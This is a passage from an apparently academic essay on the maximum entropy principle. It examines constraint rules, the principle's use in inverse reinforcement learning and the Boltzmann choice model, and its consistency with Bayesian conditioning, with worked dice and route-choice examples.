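Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, distinguishes constraints from data. Constraints are conditions on probabilities, and the principle cannot be applied without them. An investigator starts with data, such as a record of tosses or trips, and needs a further rule, which Uffink calls a constraint rule, to turn the data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of each chosen quantity equal to its average in the sample. Uffink points out that other rules are possible and lead to very different probabilities.

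Jaynes's wording allows for this. As van Enk (2014) notes in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes solves the die problem on the condition that we "interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint". Van Enk sees no particular reason to interpret them that way. He also shows that the constraint can apply at more than one level. Jaynes applies it to the probabilities of the six faces. If we instead apply it to our beliefs about the die's underlying chances, and maximise the entropy of those beliefs, the probability of a six rises from .347 to .380, with a standard deviation of .214. So even if we know the average exactly, we know little about how often this die lands on six.

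The statistician Cosma Shalizi is harsher, calling the usual rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory" in his online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). He suspects that it seems natural because we are used to distributions with a single sharp peak, where the average is a typical value. Exponential models of random networks often have two peaks, with the average between them. Matching the average to an observed network can then produce a model that would almost never generate that network.

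Jaynes defended the rule in the late 1970s with an argument from likelihood, which Caticha (2012) summarises and criticises in *Entropic Inference*. If we leave the value of the average open, maximising entropy gives an exponential distribution with an unknown multiplier. As with the taxi weights, the multiplier that makes the data most probable is the one that makes the expected value equal the sample average. Jaynes concluded that we are always justified in equating the two.

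Uffink finds the argument unsatisfactory, and even Caticha, who defends maximum entropy in general, calls its conclusion "doubly wrong". One fault is that the argument takes for granted that we have picked the relevant quantity. If we had started from the square of the number of spots, the same steps would have told us to fix the average of the squares. The other fault is that it ignores the prior probability of the multiplier, which matters in small samples. Caticha's corrected version, written for a distribution proportional to exp(θf), is

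expected value of f = sample average of f + (1/n) × slope of the log prior at θ,

where n is the number of observations and θ is the most probable multiplier given the data.

Suppose our prior for the die's multiplier is a bell curve centred on zero, the value for a fair die, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After a single six, the expected number of spots is about 4.5 instead of 6. If the sample average is 4.5, the correction shrinks as the tosses accumulate:

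| Tosses averaging 4.5 | Expected number of spots |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 4.49 |

The usual rule is therefore a good approximation when we have thousands of observations and have chosen the right quantity, but with only ten observations the answer still depends noticeably on the prior.

Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in a paper also titled *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, like the recent guide for practitioners, give the uncertain average a probability distribution and work out what this implies for the probabilities of the options. In the example with options worth 0, 1 and 2, if a person with Boltzmann probabilities averages 1.5 over 50 choices, the standard error is about 0.1. An average of 1.4 would make β 0.64, and 1.6 would make it 1.06. Jaynes had dismissed this approach as ad hoc and suggested adding a constraint on the variance instead. Cheeseman and Stutz reply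 that this would constrain the wrong thing, because the uncertainty is in our estimate of the average, while maximum entropy constrains the probabilities of the options.

### Allowing some slack

IRL has a simpler repair, which is to allow a small margin between the model's averages and the observed ones. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that they match averages from a sample, not the drivers' true averages. The margin, already the usual remedy for infinite weights, also allows for the difference between the two. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) likewise allows constraints to be exact or approximate.

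Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire proved in 2006 that such a margin amounts to a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call regularisation. With a single count, an observed average f̃ and a margin b, the learner maximises

θf̃ − log Z(θ) − b|θ|.

For a positive weight, the slope of this expression is the observed average minus the model's average minus b. The slope is zero at the peak, so the model's average is b below the observed average. For a negative weight, it is b above. In both cases the model is as close to uniform choice as the margin permits, because uniform choice has the highest entropy.

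Take the driver who made 60, 30 and 10 of her 100 trips by routes of 20, 22 and 30 minutes. Her trips averaged 21.6 minutes, while random choice would average 24. Suppose we set the margin at one standard error, and compare her with a driver who made only ten trips in the same proportions:

| Trips | Margin in minutes | Model's average trip | Weight per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, matched exactly | 0 | 21.6 | −0.185 |
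| 100 | 0.3 | 21.9 | −0.149 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.5 | −0.09 |

If the margin were 2.4 minutes or more, uniform choice would satisfy the constraint and the weight would be exactly zero.

This is a sensible way to forecast from a small sample, but it also changes the inferred reward. With these margins, the driver with ten trips appears to mind delay only about 60 per cent as much as the driver with a hundred, although both chose each option in the same proportions. A feature that rarely varies in the data may get a weight of zero even if the driver cares about it a lot. The fitted reward function doesn't distinguish features the driver is indifferent to from features with too little evidence.

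### Which averages to fix

Any dataset has far more averages than anyone uses as constraints. Caticha observes that if we know a set of measurements, we can also average their squares, their cubes and every other function of them. He argues that maximum entropy gives no answer if data are all we have, because we have no reason to choose one average over another.

We could fix every average, but Shalizi notes that this generally returns the observed distribution. For the driver above, it would return shares of .60, .30 and .10 and predict nothing about a fourth route. To get more, we have to discard some of the data and assume that the averages we keep are sufficient, meaning that they preserve all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. Shalizi points out that this rules out every model in which they aren't sufficient. If we keep only the average duration, we assume that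 the driver's preference for the 22-minute route over the 30-minute one follows the same exponential pattern as her preference for the 20-minute route.

In *On the foundations of thermodynamics* (2007), Arnold Neumaier argues that the choice of averages reflects earlier experience of which ones are likely to be relevant. He concludes that maximum entropy is reliable only if we already know the form of the right answer. He thinks Jaynes was in this position, since the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had found the exponential distribution for energies many years before. Neumaier and Westra (2011), in *Classical and quantum mechanics via Lie algebras*, add that the entropy of a distribution doesn't indicate the quality of the information behind it, because a distribution can leave very little uncertainty and still be false.

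Caticha accepts much of the diagnosis but doesn't think it discredits the method. He replies that constraints must be relevant and complete. A constraint is relevant if the quantity it fixes bears on the question, and a set of constraints is complete if it contains everything needed for a reliable answer. Knowing an average doesn't establish either. He had already said in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) that knowing an expected value does not by itself justify imposing it as a constraint.

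Caticha's example comes from physics. Nobody knows the exact expected energy of a gas, yet physicists constrain it because energy is the relevant quantity in thermal equilibrium. They leave its value open and find the multiplier with a thermometer. The constraint is complete for predicting whether two systems will be in equilibrium with each other, but far from complete for predicting where a particular molecule is. Caticha also quotes a test from Jaynes, which says that if experimenters can reproduce a large-scale phenomenon, any details they did not reproduce must be irrelevant to it.

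Neumaier and Caticha agree that the predictions are only as good as the knowledge used to choose the constraints, but they disagree about whether that is a defect of the principle. Their disagreement hardly matters for reward inference, because either way the designer needs a reason to believe that her features are the right ones.

### Twenty-two counts

A physicist typically has a few large-scale measurements and no record of individual molecules. Ziebart and colleagues had detailed traces of thousands of trips, but chose to reduce them to the averages of 22 counts, which left out much of what they knew.

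The 22 counts cover road type, speed, number of lanes, and the turns between roads. "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel costs, maintenance costs "and other factors". Most of these have no count of their own, so the road characteristics have to represent them indirectly. The taxis drove at all hours, but none of the counts includes the time of day.

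Such an omission could hide strong preferences. Suppose two routes to the airport differ only in that one uses a main road. Drivers take the main road on 10 per cent of rush-hour trips and 90 per cent of other trips, and half of their trips fall in the rush hour. They use the main road half the time overall, as they would if they chose at random, so the learner gives it a weight of zero, which implies that they don't care which route they take. With separate counts for main-road trips in and out of the rush hour, the weights would be −2.2 in the rush hour and +2.2 at other times.

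A designer could use more than 22 features without needing much more data. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the number of trips needed to estimate all the averages accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. It is harder to know whether the list of features is complete. The taxi study gives no reason, comparable to thermal equilibrium, for thinking that drivers with the same 22 averages would drive alike. On 47 per cent of withheld trips, the model's most likely route and the driver's actual route shared less than 90 per cent of their distance. An important feature may be missing, but some mismatches are also inevitable if drivers choose with noise, and this figure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

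Ziebart and colleagues say that their distribution shows no "additional preferences beyond matching feature expectations". This is true of the forecast, which gives routes with equal feature counts equal probability, but it is misleading about the reward function, because leaving a feature out sets its weight to zero. The forecaster may leave out the time of day because she doesn't know whether it matters, but the resulting reward function implies that drivers don't care about it.

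### Simon's satisficer

Jeon and colleagues constrain the average reward itself, so they don't have to justify a list of features. In Caticha's terms, they take average reward to be relevant but leave its value unspecified, as physicists do with energy. Their treatment of satisficing tests whether this constraint is also complete, meaning that nothing else about how people choose matters.

Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold. Jeon and colleagues describe him this way, then model him "abstractly" by setting his expected reward equal to the threshold. This changes a condition on every choice into a condition on the average, which can describe a very different person. Suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2 and the threshold is 1. On Simon's description, the person never takes the option worth 0. If his rewards only have to average 1, maximising entropy gives β = 0, so he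 chooses uniformly at random and takes the option worth 0 a third of the time.

We can also impose Simon's own condition, that every option worth less than 1 has a probability of zero. Maximising entropy then spreads the probability evenly over the acceptable options, which gives (0, ½, ½). The principle can therefore describe a satisficer, but the result isn't the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann probabilities with the same average of 1.5, (.116, .268, .616), suit a learner who doesn't know that the chooser is a satisficer.

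A Boltzmann learner that watches him without knowing what the options are worth will infer, as before, that the two acceptable options are equally good, because he takes them equally often, and that the third is far worse. To see how much worse, let d be the distance by which the third option falls below the other two, and set β to 1. The average log probability of his choices is then

−log(2 + exp(−d)).

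This is −1.099 when d is 0, −0.862 when d is 1 and −0.718 when d is 3. It keeps rising towards −0.693 as d grows but never reaches it, so the maximum likelihood estimate of d is infinite. That estimate implies that nothing could compensate this person for the third option, which is in fact one point worse than an option he happily accepts.

A prior keeps the estimate finite but doesn't correct it. Suppose the learner starts with a bell curve for d, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. These are its most probable values after watching the satisficer:

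| Choices observed | Inferred distance d |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the data adds nearly two points to the error, although more data would normally reduce it.

The mistake affects what a robot would do for him. Suppose after 100 choices the robot can either fetch the option worth 1 for certain, or take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the option worth 2 and a 10 per cent chance of the one worth 0. The gamble is worth 1.8 to him on average, so the robot should take it. But the inferred rewards imply that the gamble offers no gain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 3.9 points, so the robot fetches the option worth 1.

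The equivalence can hold if the threshold varies. Suppose the person's threshold on each occasion is 0 with probability .349, 1 with probability .303 and 2 with probability .349, perhaps because his tiredness varies, and that he picks at random among the acceptable options. He takes the option worth 0 a third of the time when his threshold is 0 and never otherwise, so its overall probability is .116. The probabilities of the options worth 1 and 2 are .268 and .616. His choices are then exactly Boltzmann-rational, although he satisfices every time.

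This shows that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality can produce the same behaviour. But the match depends on the thresholds having these particular probabilities, and others would have given other rules. A satisficer whose threshold varies in the right way can follow any rule that never makes a better option less probable than a worse one. So the idea that people satisfice gives no particular support to the exponential rule.

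### Averages of other quantities

Nor does fixing an average lead to the Boltzmann rule unless the quantity averaged is the reward itself, or a constant plus a multiple of it. If we fix the average of some function g of the reward, the same algebra as before gives

P(c) ∝ exp(λ g(r(c))),

where λ is the new multiplier. The principle supplies the exponential, and the designer supplies g.

One alternative is to fix the average of squared regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available reward. For example, options worth 0, 1 and 2 have regrets of 2, 1 and 0. Fixing average regret is the same as fixing average reward. Fixing average squared regret might suit people who tolerate small losses but take care to avoid large ones. Fixing the average square root of regret might suit people who care mainly about whether they got the best option.

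Simon's satisficer is convenient for comparing these, because his regrets are always 0 or 1, and squaring these numbers or taking their square roots leaves them unchanged. All three quantities average 0.5 over his choices. Three designers could therefore watch the same person, each fix an average of 0.5, maximise entropy correctly, and get these rules:

| Quantity with a fixed average | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 |
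|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of regret | .177 | .250 | .573 |
| Regret | .116 | .268 | .616 |
| Squared regret | .044 | .324 | .632 |

They disagree by a factor of four about how often he will take the worst option, which in fact he never takes.

If people followed the squared-regret rule, a Boltzmann learner would rank the three options correctly but get the distances between them wrong. It would infer that the worst option is four times as far below the best as the middle option is, when it is actually twice as far. The ranking would be enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not to evaluate a gamble, which also depends on the distances.

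Adding an option would also change the odds between existing ones. With λ unchanged, the odds of choosing the option worth 2 over the option worth 1 are about 1.9 to 1 when these are the best two available. Adding an option worth 3 raises their regrets to 1 and 2, and the odds to 7.4 to 1. The Boltzmann rule with a fixed β keeps these odds constant, so under that rule no single reward function could explain the choices from both lists.

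Shalizi notes that maximizing entropy can produce any distribution that gives every option some probability, if we fix the average of the logarithm of that distribution's probabilities. He adds that this usually gives the wrong family of distributions once the average changes. Still, deriving a choice rule from maximum entropy is no reason to favor it until someone has explained why people's choices should satisfy the constraint used.

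### No other assumptions

Jeon and colleagues claim that the Boltzmann rule adds no other assumptions. This is true for a learner who has settled on a list of options, gives them equal starting weights, and knows only the person's average reward. Jaynes claimed no more than this. He says in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that maximum entropy gives the best estimates the available information allows, "whether or not the results agree with experiment".

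The maximum entropy argument assumes that nothing beyond the constraints is known, or that nothing else matters. Cheeseman and Stutz warn that there is no good reason to believe the predictions without good reason to believe the set of constraints is complete. The assumption is doubtful for human choices, because most designers know that people stick to habits, rule out some options altogether, and take more care when more is at stake. A designer who leaves these facts out because they are hard to express as averages is making a judgement about what matters in human choice.

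Jaynes regarded a failed prediction as a sign that a constraint was missing, and a learner could use that test if the rewards were known. If the options were known to be worth 0, 1 and 2, the Boltzmann rule would give the satisficer less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the worst option 40 times in a row, so the satisficer's record would soon cast doubt on the rule. In reward inference the rewards are unknown, so the learner can adjust them until the rule fits. Once it infers that two options are equally good and the third is terrible, its predictions match the satisficer's record almost perfectly, and there is no failed prediction to indicate a missing constraint.

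## Is maximising entropy consistent with Bayesian conditioning?

Jaynes treated a failed prediction as a sign of a missing constraint, so an investigator who learns something new adds a constraint and maximises entropy again. Bayesians have an older way of using new information, called conditioning. On learning that an event e has happened, they replace the old probability of each outcome with its old probability given e. This amounts to deleting the outcomes that e rules out and scaling up the rest until they add up to 1:

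P(x | e) = P(x) / P(e) for each outcome x in e.

Maximising entropy gives the same answers as Bayesian conditioning for some kinds of information and conflicts with it for others. If the two methods always agreed, anyone who accepted conditioning would have to accept the principle of maximum entropy too. Philosophers and physicists have argued since 1971 about which method is at fault when they conflict.

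### Where the two methods agree

Result 1 in Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* is that maximising entropy and conditioning give the same probabilities if we start from a uniform distribution and learn only that certain events have happened. For example, someone who knows nothing about a die and then learns that it landed on an even number assigns probability 1/3 to each of two, four and six by either method.

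Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, gives a version that allows for earlier constraints. The methods agree if four conditions hold:

- The new information is an event on the original list of possibilities.
- It does nothing except make that event certain.
- It is consistent with the earlier constraints.
- The conditional probabilities still satisfy those constraints.

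The last condition is needed because the two methods can give different exponential distributions. Suppose we maximise entropy with the average of some quantity f fixed, so that the original probabilities are proportional to exp(θf). Conditioning on e keeps the ratios between the surviving outcomes, so θ stays the same. Maximising entropy again also gives an exponential, but θ changes if necessary to restore the original average. The answers therefore match only if conditioning leaves the average unchanged. For example, if the average number of spots on a die is fixed at 3.5 and we learn that it landed on one or six, both methods give each outcome a probability of one half.

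Relative entropy gives a neater agreement. Caticha and Giffin present Bayesian updating as a special case of minimising relative entropy from one's earlier probabilities. For any distribution p that puts all its probability on e,

D(p‖P) = D(p‖P(·|e)) − log P(e).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the distribution closest to P is the conditional one. This covers cases where the only new information is that an event happened. Information about averages is harder to handle.

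### A die that lands odd

Seidenfeld's example fixes a die's average at 3.5, which makes all six faces equally probable. We then learn that the die landed odd. Conditioning gives a third each to one, three and five, and the average falls to 3. If we instead maximise entropy with both the new information and the old average as constraints, we get

| Face | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | .333 | .333 | .333 |
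| Maximising entropy again | .216 | .318 | .466 |

The bottom row is hard to accept, because 3.5 was the average of all tosses and we have no reason to think the odd ones alone also average 3.5. If the die had landed even, the same procedure would have given .466 to two, .318 to four and .216 to six. So the probability of "two or five" rises from .333 to .466 whether the toss is odd or even, and a person who follows this procedure knows that beforehand. A bookmaker could buy from her, at her own price of .333, a ticket that pays 1 on a two or a five. Once she heard whether the toss was odd or even, he could sell the ticket back to her for .466, so she would be certain to lose .133.

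One way to avoid the conflict, used by Foley and Scharfenaker, is to restrict the prior with information about expected values and then update on direct observations with Bayes's theorem. The average of 3.5 would then give a uniform prior, and observing an odd toss would give each odd face a probability of one third.

Williamson defends maximising entropy with a dilemma. If the average must still be 3.5 after the news, conditioning is wrong, because it gives 3. If it need not, we should drop the old constraint, and the conflict may disappear. This is correct, but the investigator must then decide which constraints to keep each time she learns something. She doesn't have to decide this if she conditions, because the new average follows from the old probabilities.

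### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony considered the opposite order, in which a person starts with no information and learns the average later. They asked whether her probabilities conditional on each possible average could be the ones that maximum entropy gives.

If a person assigns probabilities to the news she might receive, the law of total probability requires her present probability for an outcome to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the news, weighted by how probable each piece of news is. For example, if she thinks her probability is equally likely to become .2 or .4, it must now be .3.

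With no information, maximising entropy gives each face of a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, a probability of one third. If we learn that the average is 2.5, the probabilities become .116, .268 and .616, the same as for the options worth 0, 1 and 2 with an average of 1.5. For the die, an average of 1.5 gives these probabilities in reverse order. In both cases, the probability of a two falls from .333 to .268. It falls to .318 if the average is 2.25 or 1.75, stays at .333 if the average is exactly 2, and doesn't rise for any average.

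Her present probability of .333 must therefore be an average of numbers that are never above .333. That is possible only if they all equal .333, so she must be certain beforehand that the average will be 2. Friedman (1973) makes the point in much this way in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, saying that a probability is already too high if it may go down but can't go up.

The original proof required one of the possible values to equal the uniform average, as 2 does here. An ordinary die doesn't meet this requirement, because its uniform average is 3.5 and no face has 3.5 spots. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removed the requirement with an argument that works for any three or more distinct values. For the six-sided die, the argument goes as follows.

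1. Each average corresponds to one multiplier β, and the maximum entropy probability of face i is exp(βi)/Z(β), where Z(β) is the sum of exp(βj) over the six faces. An average of 3.5 corresponds to β = 0.
2. By the law of total probability, averaging exp(βi)/Z(β) over the values of β she considers possible must give 1/6, for every i from 1 to 6.
3. Replace the whole number i by any number x, and call the resulting average g(x). For every β except zero, exp(βx) is a strictly convex function of x, which means that its graph curves upwards throughout. This is true whether β is positive or negative, so averaging over different values of β can't cancel the curvature.
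4. The function g is therefore strictly convex too, unless β is zero with probability one. A strictly convex curve can meet a horizontal line at most twice, but g has to equal 1/6 at six different points. So β is zero with probability one, and she must be certain that the average is 3.5.

We can see the curvature by supposing that she expects to learn that the average is either 2.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. Averaging the two maximum entropy distributions gives the probabilities she would need to start with:

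| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .20 | .16 | .14 | .14 | .16 | .20 |

They are higher at the ends than in the middle, and any other spread of possible averages also produces a curve. The theorem fails with only two outcomes, because a curve can meet a line twice. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average is the probability of heads, and a person can initially give heads a probability of one half without being certain that the coin is fair.

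### Can anyone be that certain?

The first replies tried to show that the conclusion was harmless. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, note that learning that the average is 3.5 leads to the same distribution as having no reason to prefer any face, and say this is because the two statements mean the same thing. Friedman answers that they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's principle. A person who learns that the average is 3.5 knows something about the die that a person who has heard nothing does not.

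Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, argued that a uniform distribution already implies an expected value of 3.5. Friedman replies that this is only the reasoner's best estimate, which she can hold without being certain that it won't change. He also considers less precise reports, such as that the average lies between 4 and 5. Maximising entropy then gives the same distribution as a report that the average is exactly 4, the end of the range nearest to 3.5. If the range includes 3.5, the distribution is uniform. For this to be consistent with conditioning, she would have to be certain beforehand that every reported range will include 3.5, and then no such report could change her mind.

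The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion. He argued that even a prediction with probability one is only the best prediction from limited data, and that experiments may refute it. Shimony responded that moving a die's centre of mass towards one face makes the opposite face more likely to land upwards. If a person is certain that the long-run average will be 3.5, she must give a total probability of zero to the positions of the centre of mass that would produce a different average. These positions make up most of the die's volume, and perhaps all of it except a set of zero volume. Somebody who knows only that the object is a cube with numbered faces has no grounds for such confidence about where its centre of mass lies.

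Caticha's more substantial reply is that the theorem rests on a confusion between two states of knowledge. A person who knows nothing about a three-sided die should give each face a probability of one third. A person who knows that the average number of spots is the relevant quantity, but not its value, knows something more, and should make face two less probable than the others. To show that the choice of quantity matters, Caticha relabels the faces so that one counts as 2, two as 3 and three as 1. Taking the average of these new numbers as relevant would make face one the least probable instead. If we have no reason to prefer either set of numbers, he says, we should impose neither constraint.

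This explains why the starting probabilities shouldn't be uniform for someone who already knows which average matters, but it doesn't help someone who only expects to hear an average. Suppose a friend has tested the three-sided die and promises to tell this person its average tomorrow. The promise contains no information about the die, so the person should still give each face a probability of a third today. Caticha agrees that once the person knows an average, she should maximise entropy with that average as a constraint, even if she is unsure it is relevant. She therefore knows today that her probability for a two will fall tomorrow unless the average is exactly 2.

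### Exchangeable tosses

Jaynes's solution to the Brandeis die problem sets the expected number of spots on the next toss equal to the observed average. Seidenfeld's Result 3 builds on the Friedman–Shimony theorem to show that no exchangeable Bayesian model gives these predictions. Tosses are exchangeable for a person if the probability she assigns to a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order. For example, she thinks a one followed by a three is as probable as a three followed by a one. This is a natural attitude to repeated tosses of one die.

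Two tosses are enough to show the conflict. If the first toss is a one, the average so far is 1, and maximising entropy makes it certain that the next toss will also be a one. A one followed by a three therefore has probability zero. If the first toss is a three, the average is 3, and the next toss is a one with probability .247. If the faces are equally probable on the first toss, a three followed by a one has probability .041, so the probability of getting a one and a three depends on their order.

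The conflict remains however long the finite record is, although a single toss is an unfair test because Jaynes had long records in mind. Suppose the person starts with uniform probabilities and uses the maximum entropy distribution to predict the toss after the first n. By the Friedman–Shimony theorem, she must be certain that the first n tosses will average 3.5. If all n + 1 tosses are exchangeable, she must also be certain that any n of them will average 3.5. Swapping one toss for another then never changes the total, so every toss must show 3.5 spots, which is impossible.

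### Counting long sequences

The strongest case for reconciling the two methods starts with a way of counting. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a die averaged 4.5. Many different sequences have this average, and we can group them by how often each face appears. If the faces appear with frequencies f, the number of ways to arrange them is

1000! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!), which is roughly exp(1000 × H(f)),

where n₁ to n₆ are the numbers of times each face appears. A small difference in entropy thus makes an enormous difference to the count. For every sequence in which threes, fours, fives and sixes each appear a quarter of the time, there are about 10⁹⁶ sequences with the maximum entropy frequencies.

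Jaynes's concentration theorem describes how tightly the sequences cluster. For a sequence of N tosses with the given average, let ΔH be the highest possible entropy minus the entropy of the sequence's frequencies. Across all such sequences, for large N, 2NΔH approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of faces minus the number of constraints minus one, which is four here. In 95 per cent of the sequences, 2NΔH is below 9.49, so with 1,000 tosses their entropy is within .005 of the maximum of 1.614.

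In *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985), Brian Skyrms uses long sequences to turn an average into something we can condition on. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, explains the construction with a die whose average is 5. "The average is 5" isn't an event on the list of six faces, so conditioning can't begin. Skyrms replaces the list with all 6ᴺ sequences of N tosses and makes them equally probable. He then deletes every sequence whose average isn't close to 5, which is ordinary conditioning, and looks at how often each face appears in those that remain. As N grows, the frequencies approach

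(.021, .039, .072, .136, .255, .478),

which is the maximum entropy distribution for an average of 5.

The calculation is correct and satisfies the Friedman–Shimony theorem. Nearly all long sequences average close to 3.5, so if all sequences are equally probable, the person is practically certain of that average beforehand.

### The next toss

Making every sequence equally probable is the same as assuming that the die is fair and its tosses are independent. On that assumption, a record of past tosses has no bearing on any toss outside it. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, therefore distinguishes a toss that belongs to the averaged record from a new one, and computes the probabilities for both. When six tosses average 5, they are:

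| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | .021 | .039 | .072 | .136 | .255 | .478 |
| One of the six tosses, fair die | .011 | .033 | .077 | .154 | .276 | .450 |
| A new toss, fair die | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 |
| A new toss, unknown die | .092 | .100 | .117 | .150 | .242 | .300 |

The person in the bottom row starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the six faces, so she can learn that the die is biased.

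Maximum entropy is a good approximation for a toss drawn from the record, and it improves as the record grows, but it is wrong for a very short record. If two tosses average 5, they must be a four and a six, or two fives, yet the principle gives the faces one to three a total probability of 13 per cent. For a new toss of a fair die, the principle is wrong however long the record is, because the next toss would still be uniform after a million tosses averaging 5.

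This seriously weakens Skyrms's reply. Nobody can observe a complete infinite sequence, so an observed average always comes from a finite part of it. Skyrms's conditioning gives the maximum entropy distribution for the tosses in that part and leaves the tosses outside it uniform. His method gives the maximum entropy answer for future tosses only if it conditions on the average of a sequence that includes them. Friedman had made a related objection in 1973, that a person who is unsure about the die can't treat its tosses as independent, because if a great many tosses favour some faces, later tosses will probably favour them too.

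Porta Mana does find exchangeable models that come close to maximum entropy for new tosses. They give each possible set of chances p for the faces a prior density proportional to

L! / ((Lp₁)! (Lp₂)! … (Lp₆)!),

the same expression that counts arrangements. When the number L is large, this density is highly concentrated around a fair die. But it isn't zero elsewhere, so a record much longer than L tosses can still overturn the person's confidence. Her prediction for the next toss then approaches the maximum entropy distribution for the average she observed. This doesn't contradict Seidenfeld's result, because the match is exact only in the limit.

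The behaviour as L grows is also consistent with the Friedman–Shimony theorem. The person's predictions after a long enough record come closer to maximum entropy, and her initial confidence that the average will be near 3.5 rises towards certainty. Porta Mana says he would use an L of about 50 or slightly more for ordinary dice, so the principle would become a reasonable guide only after well over 50 tosses.

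Other priors that favour a fair die give different answers. For a standard family of them, the Dirichlet priors, the limiting answer maximises Σ log p, called Burg's entropy, instead of Shannon's entropy. For the three-sided die with an average of 2.5, Burg's entropy gives (.137, .226, .637), while Shannon's gives (.116, .268, .616). Conditioning can therefore reproduce Jaynes's answer, but only with a prior chosen to have the right shape.

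### Is the certainty harmless?

Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that the Friedman–Shimony theorem is either benign or a problem for every way of enlarging the list of outcomes. It is benign because an event in an infinite space can have probability one without being logically certain. A person who gives probability one to an average of 3.5 hasn't ruled out other averages, and can still revise her opinion if she learns the average is 5.

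This is mathematically true, but she can revise her opinion only if someone tells her the long-run average itself. She treats the tosses as independent and the die as fair, so no finite run of sixes would lead her to suspect the die. Calling her certainty merely "probability one" doesn't fix this.

Yu also argues that the prior over faces, the rule for updating, and the prior over what the news will be constrain one another, so that fixing any two restricts the third. Anyone who uses an enlarged space must have some expectations about the news, so Yu sees no qualitative difference between expectations concentrated on one value and any others. Yu thinks demanding a uniform prior over possible averages would be worse, because it would mean giving up either the uniform prior over faces or a stable rule for updating.

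The critics needn't demand uniformity, though. They can object to being certain of one average while accepting many other priors. Take the three-sided die again, and suppose a person gives equal density to every possible set of chances for its faces. Each face starts with a probability of a third. These are her probabilities for a two after she learns the average, next to the maximum entropy ones:

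| Average | Maximising entropy | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | .268 | .250 |
| 1.75 or 2.25 | .318 | .375 |
| 2 | .333 | .500 |

When she conditions, her probability for a two rises if the average is near 2 and falls if it is far from 2. The rises balance the falls, so she can start with a probability of a third while being quite unsure of the average. In the corresponding space for the six-sided die, which Yu discusses, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.65 around 3.5, while in Skyrms's space the standard deviation is zero. Both spaces restrict what she may expect, but only Skyrms's requires her to be sure of something without evidence.

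### Does the conflict count against conditioning?

Williamson accepts that the methods conflict and thinks the fault lies with conditioning. He finds it ridiculous that someone should have to be certain of the average beforehand, and concludes that we shouldn't try to reproduce maximum entropy answers by conditioning. He thinks a person should work out her probabilities afresh from all her current evidence whenever that evidence changes, and that the new probabilities needn't have any particular relation to her earlier ones.

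He goes through the four conditions for agreement and argues that maximising entropy does better whenever one of them fails. If the news wasn't on the original list, a person who conditions has to add it and then invent a "prior" for it after the fact. She could use this freedom to justify anything. For example, to raise her probability that a patient has cancer from .5 to .99, she can add the statement that the moon isn't made of blue cheese, declare that the probability of cancer given this statement is .99, and condition on it.

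His next argument concerns learning about chances or frequencies. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a person knows that Peterson is Scandinavian and then learns that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes. Before that, she gave this statistic a probability of .2, and gave a probability of .1 to the statistic being true and Peterson being a Swede. Conditioning makes her probability that Peterson is a Swede .1/.2, or .5, but the evidence plainly supports .8. Maximising entropy gives .8, because it treats the statistic as a constraint on her probability.

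These examples show that conditioning can't repair an unreasonable prior, and that a person who extends the list of possibilities later can cheat. But they don't show that conditioning is wrong when the prior is sensible. If she had accepted from the start that, given the statistic, Peterson would be a Swede with probability .8, conditioning would also have led her to .8. Williamson grants this, but replies that subjective Bayesians don't require such a prior. His case is good against Bayesians who allow any prior, but much weaker against those who require probabilities to match known chances.

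Williamson also has to answer a general argument that the philosopher Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. According to the argument, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who announces in advance an updating rule other than conditioning. The ticket on "two or five" is an example. Williamson responds that in some situations a bookmaker can do this to anyone who changes her mind at all. Suppose everyone knows that a person will receive evidence that doesn't count against some claim, so her probability for it can't fall. If it rises, the bookmaker can buy a bet on the claim from her at the old price and sell it back at the new, higher one.

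However, someone who plans to condition can't consistently be in that position. If she knows that her probability won't fall and thinks it may rise, then by the law of total probability it is already too low, and she should raise it now. This is Friedman's argument about the middle face with the direction reversed. The bookmaker profits because she hasn't raised her probability, not because she conditions.

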